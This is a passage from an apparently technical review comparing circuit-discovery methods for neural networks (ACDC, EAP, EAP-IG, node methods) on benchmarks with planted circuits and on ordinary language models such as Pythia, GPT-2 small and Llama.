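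The later version of the strictness loss would catch this because it sometimes patches C₁ and C₂ together, but the 16 models in the published comparison were trained without that version.

The query, key and value inputs to a head are even less certain, since training doesn't constrain them. Gupta and colleagues merge these inputs before scoring, which avoids penalizing a method for choosing the one the model actually uses. Tan and colleagues keep them separate in their answer keys. If training also left these inputs unconstrained in Tan and colleagues' models, some of their labels may describe the compiled model but not the trained one.

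### More than one valid circuit

In the cases so far, each model had one true circuit, which the answer key might misstate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) question whether there is always only one. They trained small networks on logical functions and then tried every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

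They first listed the subnetworks, kept those that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for ways to read the neurons in each as logic gates. They found many such subnetworks, and each one they examined had several valid readings. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching all sets of neurons for ones that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's variables do. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each in several places in the network.

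InterpBench also uses an IIA of 100% as its criterion, so meeting it does not prove that a model runs only the planted program. The strictness loss removes some of this ambiguity. If patching a node never changes the answer, that node alone can't be another location for a variable that matters, but a group of nodes outside the planted circuit still could be, as C₁ and C₂ illustrate. The ambiguity also affects circuit discovery less than it would affect a full explanation, because circuit discovery only has to find the edges, not what the nodes compute.

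XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so a subnetwork that gets all four right counts as perfect. The training sets for InterpBench contain 20,000 to 120,000 inputs, which should rule out more accidental matches. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It might be enough for an explanation to predict the network's behavior or let people control it. Anyone who wants a single explanation would need stricter criteria, or several criteria that it must meet together.

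*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar ambiguity in ordinary language models. In the main task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they did three runs with each of five token selections, including common tokens and rare tokens, which produced 75 circuits in total.

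The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but each circuit generally worked on the other kind of token too. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the token groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of tokens also returned different edges, with no corresponding difference in what the circuits did.

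As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same analysis detected the difference. The analysis could therefore find separate mechanisms, at least when they were this distinct.

Scoring such runs against a single list of correct edges would treat most of the variation between them as error, even where two edges are interchangeable and equally correct.

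### What a sounder standard would need

The edge labels should come from measurements on the trained model as well as from the program. For each edge, the benchmark could publish the effects of resample, mean and zero ablation, along with the inputs and output measure used. It would give a separate label to edges that the program uses but the chosen inputs can't reveal, and would not score methods on them. The measurements would also show which edges are idle. Measuring every edge takes little compute in models with a few dozen edges, although measuring them one at a time would still miss redundant edges.

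Training could also patch edges directly. The later strictness loss patches random sets of nodes outside the planted circuit, and an edge version would patch random sets of edges outside it. These would include the direct edge from input to output and any extra edges between circuit nodes, which a node-based loss does not patch separately. This might make the model less natural, as the existing strictness loss already seems to do.

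Finally, the makers could search for other valid circuits before they publish the key. The frac_prevs model has ten heads and MLPs, so a computer can test all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of nodes. If both planted nodes are necessary and nothing else is, the 256 sets that contain both should work and the other 768 should fail. If one of those 768 works, it is a second circuit, and a method that returns it should get credit. Testing every set of edges is infeasible, because 54 edges allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ circuits, but it becomes feasible once the node search has narrowed the graph to a few nodes.

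## Do the rankings carry over to ordinary language models?

Only some of the rankings carry over. In ordinary models, as in those with planted circuits, averaging gradients along a path usually improves on plain EAP, and choosing edges usually works better than choosing nodes. But plain EAP's last place on the InterpBench models does not carry over. It had beaten ACDC on circuits that researchers found by hand in ordinary models.

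### EAP against ACDC on hand-found circuits

Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC on IOI, docstring and greater-than, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. EAP had the higher AUROC on IOI and greater-than, while ACDC with the KL divergence did better on docstring. EAP had the higher average over the three tasks.

They conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but they did not run HISP or SP. They relied on Conmy and colleagues' finding that ACDC beats both, which does not hold on compiled models with resample ablation. They also based their conclusion partly on speed, describing EAP as competitive with ACDC at recovering circuits and much faster.

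EAP did best where its scores separated the circuit from the rest of the model most clearly. The typical sizes below are root mean squares, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Syed and colleagues published:

| Task | Typical score of a circuit edge | Typical score of another edge | Ratio | Higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.141 | 0.0083 | 17 | EAP |
| Greater-than | 0.028 | 0.0022 | 13 | EAP |
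| Docstring | 1.05 | 0.21 | 5 | ACDC |

On IOI, EAP may also have gained from finding the negative heads, which lower the right answer's logit and which ACDC tends to miss. EAP ranks edges by absolute value, so an edge that lowers the logit ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. Edges from the negative heads have a typical score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for edges from the name movers. The hand-found circuit includes the negative heads, so a method that misses them matches it less closely.

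The same scores also show a weakness of EAP. Edges from the S-inhibition heads typically score only 0.05, although these heads are essential to Wang and colleagues' account of the task. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that EAP drops some of these heads when it has to return a small circuit.

### Why did EAP fall from first to last?

Syed and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits are imperfect, which makes any score against them noisier. But random errors in these circuits would push both methods' scores towards 0.5, so only a systematic error could favor EAP.

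The IOI key may favor EAP because of how it was made. Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the next, and EAP tends to return blocks of edges like these. It scores an edge by the dot product of the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver. If two senders change in similar ways and two receivers have similar gradients, all four edges between them get similar scores. ACDC would keep only some of the four if they were interchangeable. EAP would then match the key better, whether or not GPT-2 small uses all four edges. Patching each edge in the key individually, then comparing both methods with the key again, would test this explanation.

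The output measure also differed. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference, while Gupta and colleagues mostly used cross-entropy, which may have put EAP at a disadvantage. Unusual gradients inside the InterpBench models may also have hurt EAP. These causes can't be separated using the existing results because the two comparisons used different models, answer keys and output measures.

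### Scoring circuits without an answer key

The second planted IOI model, on which EAP scored respectably, comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that mainly covers ordinary language models. It has four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's color, with the answer stated in the prompt
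- ARC, a set of school science questions divided into an easy and a challenge part

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues pair a model with a task only if the model does the task reasonably well, so GPT-2 small appears only for IOI.

Nobody knows the correct circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores faithfulness instead. Let m be the logit of the clean input's answer minus the logit of the corrupted input's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

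f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

which is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and two scores summarize the resulting curve:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under f. Higher is better.
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between f and 1. Zero is best.

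CPR rewards finding components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD rewards finding all components with a strong effect, including those that work against the correct answer.

Large circuits carry most of the weight in both scores. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes and join the points with straight lines, which gives the circuit with half of the edges 40% of the weight. The complete model gets another 25%, and all the circuits with at most 5% of the edges share about 7%. A method that recovers nothing until it returns the whole graph therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random scores come close to this on the language models, with a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

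### EAP, EAP-IG and node methods on language models

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution methods and learned masks find the best circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, publish scores on test data that entrants could not see. EAP-IG here is the version that blends the clean and corrupted inputs, and the node method also averages gradients:

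| Task and model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, node method | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma | 1.29 | 3.20 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
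| Multiple choice, Gemma | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.87 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC easy, Gemma | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC challenge, Llama | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 rows. On CMD, it is better in four rows, worse in three and tied in four.

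The two scores must come from different circuits. EAP-IG's CPR of 3.20 on Gemma means that, on a weighted average, its incomplete circuits preferred the right answer almost four times as strongly as the full model did. Those circuits could not also have a CMD of 0.04, because CMD counts overshooting the full model as distance from it. Presumably the CPR circuits contain the edges with the highest positive scores, and the CMD circuits those with the largest absolute scores. If so, plain EAP identifies which edges matter about as well as EAP-IG does, but is worse at telling whether they help or hurt. An edge can belong to a planted circuit whatever the sign of its effect, so CMD is the fairer comparison with the InterpBench results, and EAP and EAP-IG have almost the same CMD.

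EAP-IG's success is slightly surprising. Syed and colleagues found that the edges whose effects EAP overestimated most came from the embeddings, and they suspected that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. This version of EAP-IG computes its gradients at such averages.

Node methods usually do worse, as they did on planted circuits. Without averaged gradients, the node method has a CPR of at most 0.30 in seven of the 11 rows, barely above the 0.25 for recovering nothing. On multiple choice, however, the node method with averaged gradients has a higher CPR than EAP-IG on both Gemma and Llama, and the difference is large on Llama.

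Exact patching of each edge changed rank the most. It did worse than random scores on the planted IOI model, but on IOI in GPT-2 small its CPR of 2.30 beat EAP-IG's 1.85. On Qwen, EAP-IG was ahead again, with 1.63 against 1.21. Results on the planted IOI model therefore did not predict how well exact patching would do at the same task in an ordinary model, though AUROC and CPR measure different things.

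The good results for learned masks call for some caution because these methods directly optimize faithfulness, which is also what the benchmark measures. A mask can partly reproduce a model's behavior with a circuit that the model does not use, as SP did in Conmy and colleagues' test with shuffled weights. Mueller and colleagues test circuits on new inputs, which shows whether a circuit works beyond the examples used to find it, but not whether the full model uses it.

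The benchmark's main comparison also leaves out ACDC, so it does not settle the original contest with EAP.

### Do newer methods change the order?

Arad and colleagues organized a public competition on this benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, most of them built on EAP or EAP-IG.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning initialized with the EAP-IG scores. The average had a higher CPR than EAP-IG on all three combinations they tried (for example, 2.43 versus 1.85 on GPT-2 small). Averaging should help if the methods make different mistakes, and their different biases on toy networks are consistent with that.

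Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected. They noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some examples and negative on others from the same task, so they recomputed the scores on random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges and filled the rest by absolute value. Their CPR was higher than EAP-IG's on seven of nine combinations. Their CMD usually matched EAP-IG's, but on multiple choice in Llama it was 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14.

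Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, their method had a CPR of 2.24 in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen. Plain EAP's CPR also fell, from 1.20 to 0.26. Rankings can thus fail to carry over even between ordinary models, and GPT-2 small, the most common test case for circuit discovery, may be a poor guide to other language models.

### ACDC and EAP-IG at the same circuit size

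ACDC and EAP-IG were indistinguishable on the InterpBench models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where the task is to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, they are far apart. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, then had EAP-IG select the same number of edges:

| Pythia model | Accuracy of ACDC circuit | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit, same size | Accuracy of larger EAP-IG circuit |
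|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 (1.5 times the edges) |
| 160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2 times) |
| 410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5 times) |

They point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge independently, so its top edges may not connect into a working circuit. An edge into a head is useless if the circuit lacks the edge that carries the head's output onwards. ACDC checks the remaining graph after every removal, which protects it from this mistake.

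Disconnected edges are much less of a problem in InterpBench, where about half of the 16 main circuits seem to consist of two edges through one MLP. By contrast, ACDC's circuits for Pythia-1.4B contain about 2,300 of the model's 80,581 edges. Tests on tiny circuits can't show how well a method finds thousands of edges that must connect to each other.

These results seem to conflict with EAP-IG's good scores in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark gives little weight to circuits as small as ACDC's, which could explain part of the conflict but not all of it. EAP-IG's CMD on arithmetic in Llama rounds to 0.00, which is possible only if its circuits with 2% of the edges come, on average, within 25% of the full model's result.

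How success is measured probably matters more. Faithfulness in the benchmark depends only on the logits of the clean and corrupted answers, while accuracy for the Pythia circuits requires the right token to have the highest logit in the vocabulary. A circuit can therefore give the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted one but give an unrelated token a higher logit still. Measuring both faithfulness and accuracy on the same circuits would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

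ACDC also had practical problems on Pythia. The original code failed in preliminary tests, so the researchers used another implementation. Finding 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. The thresholds they chose differed by a factor of six between models, so a threshold that works on a planted model does not show which one to use for a language model.

### Different inputs, different edges

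The Pythia circuits varied with token frequency and between repeated runs, each of which used newly sampled sequences. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit:

| Pythia model | Overlap between runs, same token frequency | Overlap between runs, different token frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
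| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, which is 56% for Pythia-1.4B and tokens of the same frequency. If one of these circuits served as the answer key, an equally accurate circuit from the next run would miss 44% of the "correct" edges. Hand-found circuits are just as arbitrary as answer keys wherever a model has interchangeable edges, so a small difference in AUROC between two methods on such a key means very little.

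To test whether the variation mattered functionally, the researchers added the edges that appeared for only one token frequency to the edges common to all frequencies. The resulting accuracy gain on other frequencies was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own frequency.

The choice of inputs can still matter. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common tokens. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits found on common words transferred better to rarer words than the reverse.

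Most studies keep all the outgoing edges of the selected nodes, which can make methods look equally good even when one method's edges are much better. In the Pythia models, keeping all these edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all frequencies by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

### What merging token positions hides

Most discovery methods give each edge one score or one keep-or-remove decision for the whole input. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit specifies the positions at which its heads act, but the edge list derived from it to score ACDC omits the positions.

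Merging positions can hide an important edge. Suppose EAP adds up an edge's contributions at all positions before taking the absolute value:

score = |Σ over positions of (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient|

If an edge contributes 0.6 at the second "John" and −0.6 at the last token, its score is 0, even though patching it at either position could change the answer. Small contributions at many positions can also add up to a high score for an edge that has no clear role at any of them.

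ACDC does not add estimates in this way, but it keeps or removes an edge at every position at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* names this as a limitation of its transfer tests, citing 2025 work on the problem by Haklay and colleagues. If rare and common tokens used the same edge at different positions, the merged circuit would include both uses and transfer perfectly. To check for this, the researchers estimated how the importance of shared edges was distributed over positions. They found statistically significant but tiny differences in this distribution across token frequencies.

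When a planted circuit's program performs the same steps at every position, as frac_prevs does, a method that merges positions loses little. Such circuits are therefore a poor test of how much merging positions hurts a method on tasks like IOI, where different steps happen at different words.

### Does failure on a small model predict failure on a large one?

Gupta and colleagues predict that methods that fail on small planted models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is plausible, because a planted model is an easy case.

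Plain EAP's results are evidence against Gupta and colleagues' prediction. EAP did much worse than the other methods on InterpBench, yet its CMD is only 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, which is far from the most advanced model but much larger than any in InterpBench. A faithful circuit can still contain the wrong edges, so EAP might be failing on Llama in a way that CMD doesn't detect. But the prediction was about faithfulness, which CMD does measure, so it was wrong in this case.

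The tests on planted models are better at exposing specific errors. For example, ACDC will keep only one of two redundant edges wherever a language model contains an OR gate. But a planted model can't show how often OR gates occur in language models, which determines how much this error matters for a ranking.

Success on a planted model carries over even less reliably. EAP-IG matched ACDC on InterpBench but recovered almost none of the copying behavior in Pythia-1.4B with a circuit of the same size. To predict this failure, a planted test would need a circuit with hundreds of edges in a model that uses the same components for other tasks.
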